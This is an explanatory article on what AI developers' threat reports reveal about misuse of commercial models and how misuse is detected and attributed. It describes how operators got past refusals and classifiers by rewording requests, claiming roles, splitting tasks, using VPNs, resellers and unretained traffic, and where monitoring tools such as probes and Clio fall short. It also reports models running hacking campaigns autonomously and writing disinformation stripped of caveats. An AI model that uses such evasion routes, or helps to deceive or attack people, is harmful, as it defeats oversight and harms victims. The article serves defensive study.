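# Malicious use of commercial AI models despite safeguards: what developers' threat reports show

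## What are developer threat reports, and which safeguards do they concern?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models and publish threat reports, which are accounts of people who used such models to spread propaganda, defraud strangers or break into computer networks. In a fairly typical report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 25, 2026), OpenAI described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI does not offer its models there, so the users connected through VPNs, which make a computer appear to be in another country. They wrote their instructions in Russian, asked for social media comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Many of the comments promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community with a street address in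 Israel and a website full of scholarly articles. ChatGPT had not written the articles; of the 36 that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Most of the posts drew few views, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

A threat report is a developer's published account of misuse that it found and acted against. The operator is the person or group that misuses the model (the companies mostly write "threat actor"). The Burke Institute campaign was an influence operation, meaning an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's write-up has separate parts for the people involved, what they did with AI, what they did without it, and how far the campaign spread. This separation is useful because a reader who saw only the fake institute might think ChatGPT had built it, when the operators had used ChatGPT for little more than promotional posts and some logos.

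Most measurements of safeguards come from laboratory tests, in which a tester sends harmful requests to a model and counts how many it answers. If a model answered 12 of 200 requests, for example, the tester could report a failure rate of 6% and repeat the test on next year's model. But the tester can't tell whether anyone outside the laboratory wants those answers or could use them successfully. Threat reports describe real operators and, in many cases, real victims, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because the developer knows only about the operators it caught and chooses which of those to write about. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

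### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit misuse. Commercial models have several layers of safeguards, which differ considerably in how much of an operator's activity they cover. The list below roughly follows the order in which they apply to a request, though a developer may well run an automated filter before the model produces any output.

Access controls apply to an individual account at sign-up, before there is any conversation to judge. Developers block some countries, ask for an email address or phone number and a means of payment, and require proof of identity for some products. The Burke Institute case shows how easily someone can get around a regional block with a VPN. Sign-up details can still be useful later, though. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of accounts whose activity overlapped with known hacking groups, notes that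 someone had reportedly used the email address behind one ChatGPT account to send phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Asking for an email address had not kept the user out, but the address linked the account to activity outside ChatGPT.

The next safeguard is refusal, in which the model declines a request because its developer trained it to. The model can rely only on the conversation, which includes the latest message, the earlier ones, and any standing instructions from whoever built the product. One of the earliest refusals documented in a threat report appeared in February 2024, when Microsoft described a model declining to help a Chinese state-linked group it calls Salmon Typhoon with code that looked malicious. Microsoft's March 2026 report *AI as tradecraft* describes operators who have learned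 to reword a forbidden request, claim a respectable role, or spread their instructions over several exchanges. The model cannot check whether someone who claims to be a security student is telling the truth.

Classifiers are separate automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers. A classifier typically scores a single message or answer, sometimes together with the conversation around it. Unlike refusal, it doesn't depend on the model's own judgment, so an operator who talks the model into helping still has to get the request and the answer past a second system. The developer can also update a classifier without retraining the model. But classifiers still work by examining content, and much of the content in the threat reports looks ordinary. Microsoft describes North Korean remote workers, a group it calls Jasper Sleet, who get hired at foreign companies under false identities.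 They asked AI tools for lists of culturally suitable names and for email address formats, and used AI to answer technical questions and keep up with messages from colleagues. None of these requests looks harmful on its own, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many honest office workers.

The harmless pieces reveal misuse only when someone looks at a whole account over days or weeks, or at many accounts together. This happens in later review, where automated tools flag suspicious activity and investigators examine it. Some misuse is hard to recognise even from a whole account. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), a Japanese article on Google's findings, covers attempts to copy Google's models by distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. One such campaign used more than 100 million prompts. The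 people behind these campaigns send their queries through proxies and spread them over thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts, so a reviewer who opened any one account might see only what looks like a customer who uses the model heavily.

The last layer is account-level enforcement, which means acting against the user rather than a single request. Bans are its best-known form, but it also includes limiting an account and watching for a banned operator's return. A ban prevents everything the account might have done next, harmful or not, but does not undo what it has already done. Enforcement can also help improve the earlier layers. Google describes an operator who pretended for several weeks to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legitimate hacking competition, while working on phishing and break-ins. Google disabled the operator's assets, and Google DeepMind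 then used the observations to strengthen both its classifiers and the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar process, listing its team's work as six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share.

The threat reports cover these layers very unevenly. They mainly record review and bans, since a case normally begins with an account that got in and got at least some answers. An operator who gave up after a regional block or a single refusal is unlikely to appear in them. Coverage also varies by model. Anthropic's September 2026 cases involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and, apart from one distillation case, none involves the more capable Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic points to the extra safeguards on Mythos, which greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may be the reason, but the count would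 also be lower if these models had been in use for less time or if some misuse had not yet been found.

### Chat, programming interface and reseller

How much the developer can see also depends on how the operator reaches the model. With a chat product such as ChatGPT, the developer runs the website and the app, so it holds the sign-up details, the payment record and normally the conversations, all attached to one account. Operations run through chat products, such as the Burke Institute operation, are therefore the easiest to investigate.

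A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The software identifies itself with a key, a secret string that works like a password. The developer receives the requests and knows whose key came with them, but may not know the person behind them. A company that builds a writing assistant on top of a model can have thousands of users behind a single key, so a fraudster's requests may be a tiny share of its traffic. The API also suits agentic use, in which the model carries out a chain of steps with tools instead of only answering questions. A program then writes most of the requests, and each may cover a small technical part of a job without stating the job's purpose.

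Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their conversations. Refusals still work, and classifiers can too, because both act while the request is being processed. The arrangement weakens later review the most. Unless the contract makes an exception for flagged material, investigators have no text to go back to, so they cannot piece together an operation whose messages each looked harmless. Sales through a cloud company cause a milder version of this problem, since the cloud company may have customer details that the developer lacks.

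Developers can see least about an operator who goes through a reseller, an intermediary that sells access to a model, often through false accounts or stolen keys, because the account details then describe the reseller or a victim. Google's reports call this trade "LLMjacking". Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) explains it as the theft of AI accounts or the hijacking of cloud computing resources to run expensive models without paying, and Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* adds the resale of such access through underground proxy services. In one of Anthropic's cases, an intruder stole an AI key from a company and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so anyone who looked up the key's owner during that time would have found the company.

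### The reports since February 2024

Threat reports predate today's AI chatbots. *Propagandists are using AI too* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), by two researchers of influence operations, traces them to the years after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, when Facebook, YouTube and Twitter set up integrity teams and began regularly disclosing covert networks on their platforms. OpenAI published its first report on influence operations one day after Meta released one of these disclosures, which it clearly resembled, according to the article.

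Threat reports on AI models began in February 2024 with a joint disclosure by Microsoft and OpenAI. It covered five groups that Microsoft links to states: Forest Blizzard (Russia), Emerald Sleet (North Korea), Crimson Sandstorm (Iran), and Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon (China). The groups researched targets, fixed scripts, translated papers and drafted phishing emails, and Microsoft concluded that they were treating AI as another productivity tool. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely. It disabled all accounts and assets associated with the groups, and promised to notify other AI companies whenever it noticed a known attacker on their services.

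OpenAI has published these reports most often. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), released in May, covered five networks, including operators from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. By October, in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), the company counted more than 20 operations and networks since January. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) followed in February 2025. OpenAI reused that title for the June 2025 edition, which had ten cases, and the October 2025 edition, by which time the total since February 2024 had passed 40 networks. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, was another collection, mostly of scams and covert influence operations. The next reports were narrower. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, described two clusters of accounts,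 and the Burke Institute report, published in August, described one.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported on one Russian and one Iranian operation. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI gave the Russian operation a five, its highest rating to date, on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to measure how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, so OpenAI's evidence was largely the operation's internal documents.

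Google's series began in January 2025 with the study *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. Google updated it that November with the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), named after the Google Threat Intelligence Group, and published further editions in February, May, September and November 2026. The reports have described the threat in steadily stronger terms. In November 2025, Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", with malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. The May 2026 edition describes industrial-scale use. The November 16, 2026 edition, the most recent report from any of the four companies, is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

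Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to carry out attacks with a high degree of autonomy. A long report followed in September 2026, covering activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, fraud, surveillance, work on conventional weapons, misuse in biology, and distillation. The first three had appeared in earlier threat reports. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, notes cases with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic labels the hacking groups it tracks with GTG numbers, short for Generative Threat Group. For example, it calls a Russian espionage operation GTG-20006. Other companies use their own names for the same groups, which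 makes it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same operator.

### Four vantage points

The four companies' reports draw on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic work chiefly from activity on their own models, but OpenAI also traced the Burke Institute comments to the platforms where they appeared, and Anthropic lists intelligence partners and public sources among the origins of its leads. In the May 2026 edition of its tracker, Google names three sources: activity on its model Gemini, its own research, and the work of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that companies call in after a break-in. In 2024, Microsoft started from the infrastructure of attackers it already knew. It was tracking more than 300 of them, and it passed what it saw to OpenAI, which could look for the matching accounts. In 2026, Microsoft reported on groups it tracks and also examined malware for signs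 that an AI model had helped to write it, such as emoji used as status markers and chatty comments in the code.

| Publisher | Main sources of evidence | Best placed to see | Poorly placed to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accounts on its own models; public traces of the operation | What the operator asked for and received | Work done with other companies' models |
| Anthropic | Activity on Claude; tips from partners and public sources | The same, including long agentic sessions | Work done with other companies' models |
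| Google | Gemini activity; Mandiant's investigations; its own research, including underground forums | AI use as part of an actual break-in | Conversations with models other than Gemini |
| Microsoft | Infrastructure and malware of groups it tracks; cooperation with OpenAI | What known attackers do over months and years | Operators it does not yet track; most refusals |

The blind spots matter because operators do not always use a single company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in their work. Four months earlier, OpenAI had described a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video model. OpenAI could see the prompts, but finding out whether the other model made the videos or refused would require the other company's records.

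Refusals are the evidence that outside investigators are most likely to miss. The company that runs a model can log a refused request, but a security firm examining a hacked server finds the code that a model wrote, usually with no sign of which model wrote it or how many others refused. Microsoft's malware evidence can therefore show that hackers use AI, but it is nearly useless for judging any particular safeguard.

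Some of the disagreement between the reports probably also comes from differences in what each company can observe. In March 2026 Microsoft wrote that it had seen early experiments with agentic AI but nothing at scale, and that unreliability was holding attackers back. Six months later Anthropic wrote that in most of the cyber operations in its report, the AI had executed or orchestrated the work itself. The gap is partly due to timing, since Anthropic's cases run to August, and partly to Anthropic's preference for notable cases. But Anthropic could also see the sessions in which Claude ran the commands, whereas on a victim's network a command issued by an agent can look much the same as one typed by a person.

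## How do the companies find misuse and identify who is behind it?

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering a virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was due to take place at a military institute. Although the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic's staff investigated because the combination of the research and the institute worried them. They connected the request with a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the US and used a zero data retention service to hide what its users were asking. But its developers had also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and false accounts, to help build the platform, and this is probably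 how the investigators learned so much about it.

### From a first signal to a published case

The first signal in that case came from an automated filter. It can also come from the staff who enforce the usage rules, from another organisation, or from published research. Microsoft started its 2024 investigation from the computers of hackers it was already tracking. Sometimes Anthropic starts with the user instead of the content. In one sweep, it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it regards as adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like this can find projects that no filter would flag, but it also requires reviewing the work of many people who are doing nothing dangerous.

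Investigators then review the conversations to work out what the user was trying to do. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a user asked Claude to rewrite a tool that collects data from websites and to improve its search features. Many programmers make similar requests, but the rest of the account's activity showed that the user was collecting leaked passwords for security cameras and wanted to break into the cameras.

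Next, they look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. Anthropic found one man in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts, and in another case it traced logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. These links vary a lot in strength. Two Chinese surveillance operations connected through the same commercial VPN server, but such servers have many users, so this alone would be weak evidence that the same people ran both.

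Investigators then look for evidence outside the platform. In an operation that used Claude to write for about 70 fake local news sites, they found that someone had registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them all behind a single deployment. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Investigators can also search for the model's text. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly, which is very strong evidence that somebody published what Claude wrote.

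Companies often act before they finish investigating. The suspected state-sponsored hacking campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 targeted roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes ten days in which investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. An early ban presumably limits the damage but also warns the operator and cuts off further evidence.

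Finally, the developer shares what it has learned, usually domain names, account names and descriptions of the operator's habits, but makes only part of this public. When Anthropic exposed a network of deceptive dating apps, it described how the apps had got past app store review but left their publishers' identities out of the report and gave them directly to Apple and Google. Shared findings can also prompt another company's investigation. A tip from OpenAI, for example, led Anthropic to a political operation in Kenya.

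### The automated tools

A large developer receives far more messages than its staff could read, so automated tools select which ones a person looks at. The classifiers described earlier score each exchange, and a high score leads to a block or a review.

A probe does a similar job with less computation. While a language model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers that represent the text internally. A probe is a small model trained to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany harmful requests. The main model produces the numbers anyway, so only the probe adds computation, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole text again. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers describe using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short texts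 did not work reliably on long ones.

This weakness matters because much of the hacking now happens in long agentic sessions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, 80% of which had misused Claude Code, its agentic programming tool. Requests alone did not always reveal the most dangerous operators. The November 2025 espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 known attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had Claude carry out one step after another without waiting for a person. Anthropic has extended its classifiers and probes to cover more of the behaviour typical of high-risk accounts, and is developing separate signals for such chained, autonomous work.

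Classifiers and probes intrude relatively little on privacy because they can score a request without a person reading it or the company storing it. But a score gives an investigator little to follow up, and it doesn't reveal a pattern spread over many requests that are individually harmless. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why Anthropic built a tool that looks at a user's activity as a whole.

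Hierarchical summarisation works in two stages. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and whether anything happened in the real world. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, normally all from one user, and writes a report on the pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions so a reviewer can check the originals. Anthropic gives the model a list of harms to look for and tells it to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

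Anthropic's reviewers compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether the activity was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These are good results for the first stage, but the second stage picks out the users, and Sumers and colleagues publish no figures for how often that stage is right. They did check its harm ratings against human judgments, but reviewers started with the summary of a user's activity and read the underlying conversations only if the summary suggested a violation. If a summary had made a fraudster look like an ordinary customer, the reviewer would probably have missed the mistake too.

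The summaries describe individual users, and Anthropic protects their privacy by restricting access. Only its safeguards team uses the tool, and the company gives the summaries the same access controls as the original conversations.

Clio, another Anthropic tool, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), looks for patterns across many users. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. The software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and uses the embeddings to sort the descriptions into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary, and groups the clusters into broader categories that an analyst can browse. Analysts don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Processing 100,000 conversations cost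 Anthropic about $49.

In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. They also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, because it may include innocent users.

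When Anthropic uses Clio to research how people use Claude, several layers protect privacy. The model leaves private details out of its descriptions, and the system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that is too small. Another model then checks the cluster summaries and removes any that still contain private information. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private data in the final clusters.

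That result does not apply to misuse investigations. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Staff would need that link to ban anyone. A small number of authorised staff can see the results, and only designated reviewers may read the flagged conversations. The privacy of a user under investigation therefore depends on Anthropic's internal rules, and outsiders can't easily check how well the company follows them.

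In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but the test did not measure what share of harmful operations it finds. Clio is also poorly suited to rare events, because a single person planning something terrible in one conversation does not form a cluster.

Anthropic has used Clio to look for mistakes in its own classifiers, which comes closer to measuring detection. A Claude model rated how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its average rating for each cluster with how often the classifiers had flagged that cluster. The correlation was 0.71, where a perfect correlation would be 1, so the two measures agreed broadly but far from completely. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers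 with questions about networks, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play.

The researchers calculated these numbers by treating another model's opinion as correct, so some of the apparent errors may be that model's. Claude may also have refused some of the unflagged requests, so they did not necessarily succeed. The figures date from 2024, and Anthropic has since changed both its models and its classifiers.

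### How Anthropic found nine influence operations

Tests like these do not show which tools lead to actual cases. The best public evidence on that is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which explains how the company found each of nine influence operations.

| Operation | Claude accounts | Origin of the case, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner |
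| Fake local news sites run by a French advertising agency | 1 | Ongoing investigations in the region |
| Election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | 1 | Internal detections |
| Russian state-media news desks | 4 | Internal detections |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | 3 | Internal investigations |
| Fake news in favour of Bangladesh's Awami League party | 29 | Internal investigations |
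| Impersonation and recruitment by the Iranian opposition group MEK | Not stated | Internal investigations |
| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood linked to the United Arab Emirates | 1 | Internal investigations |

Two of the nine cases began with a tip, and Anthropic credits the other seven to its own work. The term "internal investigations" is vague, since such an investigation might start with an automated alert, an investigator's hunch, or a name from an earlier case. Anthropic mentions "internal detections" for only two operations, so it is unclear how many cases the automated tools found by themselves.

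In the two cases that came from outside, much of what made the accounts suspicious was information that Claude's conversations may not have contained. Most of the Central African material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a research group that studies Russian influence, helped to confirm the identities of the people behind the radio content. The Kenyan operator asked for batches of 50 political tweets and used the same template to advertise shops. OpenAI knew about this activity because someone it had acted against before had come back. Internal detection may therefore be weakest when an operation produces normal-looking journalism or marketing and the incriminating facts are outside the conversations.

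But this explanation doesn't fully fit the Central African case. The same operator produced forged government documents, and Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Those are much stronger warning signs than a slanted news story. Anthropic does not say whether the refusal raised an alert, or whether anyone would have acted on it without the tip.

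The share of operations that internal detection misses could be higher or lower than two in nine. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and its tools may have caught many less interesting ones without help. More importantly, the tally leaves out every operation that nobody found. Suppose that 100 influence operations used Claude during this period, and that Anthropic found 20 of them itself and heard about five more from others. Anthropic would then have found 80% of the known cases itself, even though it had missed 80% of all the operations.

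Tips depend on which subjects outside researchers study, so they are not a random sample of what Anthropic missed. A group that follows Russian mercenaries, for example, is unlikely to notice a marketing firm in Nairobi.

A larger collection would have the same problem. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, which were chosen because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues argue that operators really were moving towards riskier activity, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

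### Working out who is behind an operation

Users often tell the model who they are. The Iranian operators hid their location with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Users have a reason to share such details, since a model can write a better ministry document if it knows which ministry the document is for. Anthropic also had documents with the institutions' branding in the footers, and public sources that confirmed the roles of some of the people.

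People also lie to models. A user working on a system to intercept torpedoes claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, though it could not say which one. In another case, a group developing attack drones in Russia claimed to be funded by the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify this and judged the group to be freelancers. Details that users reveal by accident while working probably deserve more weight than claims that would help to get a request approved or make the user look important.

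Investigators can check such claims against account data and shared infrastructure, including login records, network addresses, and servers that several accounts or websites have in common. The 70 fake news sites looked independent, but their shared hosting led investigators to a single operator account, and they traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Some of the content suggested that the work was paid for by a customer with an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that any government had directed the work. Investigators may need separate evidence to identify the person using an account, that person's employer and the employer's client.

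Earlier research by outsiders sometimes helps the companies identify who is behind an account. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It connected the platform with the company S2T, partly because the software closely resembled a product in a leaked company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Such matches are useful, but investigators who already have a suspect in mind may be too quick to see ambiguous details as fitting that suspect.

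Investigators used to treat a technically advanced attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable signal, because individuals with AI tools now run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

Developers rate their confidence as high, medium or low based on the strength of the evidence, and Anthropic does not attach percentages to these ratings. It linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to UAE government officials with high confidence. The operator's standing instruction file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic found that the operator had funded the network of social media accounts that spread the content. The public report doesn't explain how much weight Anthropic gave each piece of evidence, so readers can see why it suspected the UAE but can't fully reconstruct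 its level of confidence.

One operation tried to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur armed units in Syria. Anthropic describes it as aligned with the Chinese government without qualification, but has low confidence about whether the operator was a contractor working for state security or part of the state security service. The operator worked in Chinese, pursued targets that matched the priorities of Chinese state security, and drafted bids to sell surveillance systems to government clients. A contractor would draft such bids, but they don't prove who ordered the recruitment.

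A company may be more confident about some findings in a case than others. For one Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same operator, and medium confidence that the operator was a contractor with government clients. A news article that reported only "high confidence" would mislead readers about what Anthropic was sure of.

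### What the developer cannot see

An AI developer may see the people behind an influence operation choose their targets and write their first drafts, while a social media company usually notices the operation only after its posts are circulating. But the developer sees only the work that passes through its model.

In the Central African case, the operator seems to have done most of the planning before sending Claude any instructions. The operator in Bangladesh had Claude write prompts for images that Claude could not generate, then probably used them with another company's model. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop software for guided weapons had also built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the overall weapons programme. Because of these gaps, an investigator may overlook the most dangerous part of a project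 because it took place elsewhere, or overestimate the model's role because the model's share is the only one on record.

Developers can also miss misuse in conversations that they deliberately do not keep. Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio cover consumer accounts and a subset of the traffic from customers who use its programming interface directly, but exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. The scientists' platform took advantage of this kind of arrangement, and its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention after Anthropic had banned the accounts it found. Anthropic now argues that safe access to its models for advanced biology requires some data retention. Retention would make misuse easier to investigate, but customers with legitimate secrets would have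 to trust Anthropic with them.

The developer also loses sight of an operation when the content leaves its platform. When Anthropic published its first threat report in 2025, it had not confirmed real-world success in three of the four cases: the security cameras, a recruitment scam, and a beginner's malware. Investigators can search for published text, but this works badly when the operator has turned it into video or posted it under unknown names. Anthropic never identified all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi material. In the Malaysian case, it had the operator's dashboards, which recorded likes and views in the millions for one senior official's account. But Anthropic could not verify these numbers, and the operator had reason to inflate them because it was selling the platform to clients.

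## What have influence operations used the models for, and did they reach anyone?

The Kenyan operator gave Claude a topic, some talking points and a few hashtags, and got back batches of tweets meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator had already decided on the message, so according to Anthropic, they used Claude mainly for volume and an authentic tone.

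Other operators used Claude to produce news content. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. A contractor used it to write in Latin American Spanish for another branch of Sputnik, and an employee of a state-owned outlet used it to write screen captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

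Operators also used the models to invent people or imitate real ones. People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic could tell, did not know AI was involved.

Much of the work was administration and programming. Iranian propaganda institutions had Claude write operating manuals, lists of targets, and organisational plans for the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader. The operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and another script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube weeks ahead. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose account OpenAI banned, mainly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations.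 The public never sees such paperwork, but it gives a developer an unusual view of what an operation claims to have achieved.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an influence operation spread. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed it for investigators who have to judge a live operation quickly and can't poll its audience before and after. The rating depends on how many platforms the operation uses and whether its content breaks out, meaning people outside the community where the operator planted it pass it on.

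- Category One operations stay on one platform and in one community. In 2017, a Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and had died out within a couple of hours.
- Category Two operations either break out on a single platform or post on several platforms without breaking out on any. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted to its posts.
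- Category Three operations break out on several platforms but have not reached the mainstream media. Few operations stay here for long, because a story that spreads this widely usually attracts journalists.
- Category Four operations get into the mainstream media. Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations that came from a fake Iranian website.
- Category Five operations have a celebrity or politician repeating their message. The actor Woody Harrelson, for example, shared a false claim about 5G and Covid-19 on Instagram.
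- Category Six operations cause a policy response or some other concrete action, or call for violence. Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016 reached this level when senior party officials resigned.

The scale measures how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. In May 2016, a Russian troll farm organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring firearms to one of them. Nimmo puts this in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. The rating makes more sense as a warning than as a measure of success, because investigators who had known about the rallies beforehand would have had to treat them as urgent. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that assessing influence requires comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably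 have done anyway. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attempts this comparison in the cases below.

Anthropic's nine operations of September 2026 range from Category One to Category Four:

| Operator | What Claude did | Scale | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged documents | Daily output for one radio station | Four |
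| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news articles | About 70 sites, at least 8,913 articles | Two |
| Istanbul technology company selling an election platform for Malaysia | Voter targeting, software for fake accounts, rewritten news, dossiers | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | Share of the outlets' output unknown | Not rated |
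| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Plans, manuals, personas, posts in six languages | More than 100 channels in one of the three operations | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | False headlines and stories, image prompts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| People linked to the MEK | Impersonation, profiles of individuals, social media content | More than 500 channels searched for targets | Two |
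| Unidentified operator in Kenya | Political tweets | Batches of 50 | One |
| Operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Briefings, UN testimony, files on critics | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

Anthropic seems to apply the scale rather loosely. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos spread beyond the accounts that posted them. By Nimmo's definition this would be Category Two, unless some of those accounts belonged to people outside the operation. Anthropic put the operation linked to the Emirates in Category Three mainly because it ran on several platforms. A one-category difference between two of these cases therefore doesn't mean very much.

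### A French agency and its 70 newsrooms

LKM had Claude write original articles for its false news sites and rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant. Each request specified the same data format, an exact length, and three or four links to other articles on the site. This let LKM's software publish the results automatically, and LKM designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings.

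LKM sometimes rewrote one story with opposite slants for different audiences. It also added politics to stories that had none, or moved a story to an unrelated part of the world without its original context. The articles appeared in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts. According to Anthropic, the network's political positions changed depending on who was paying.

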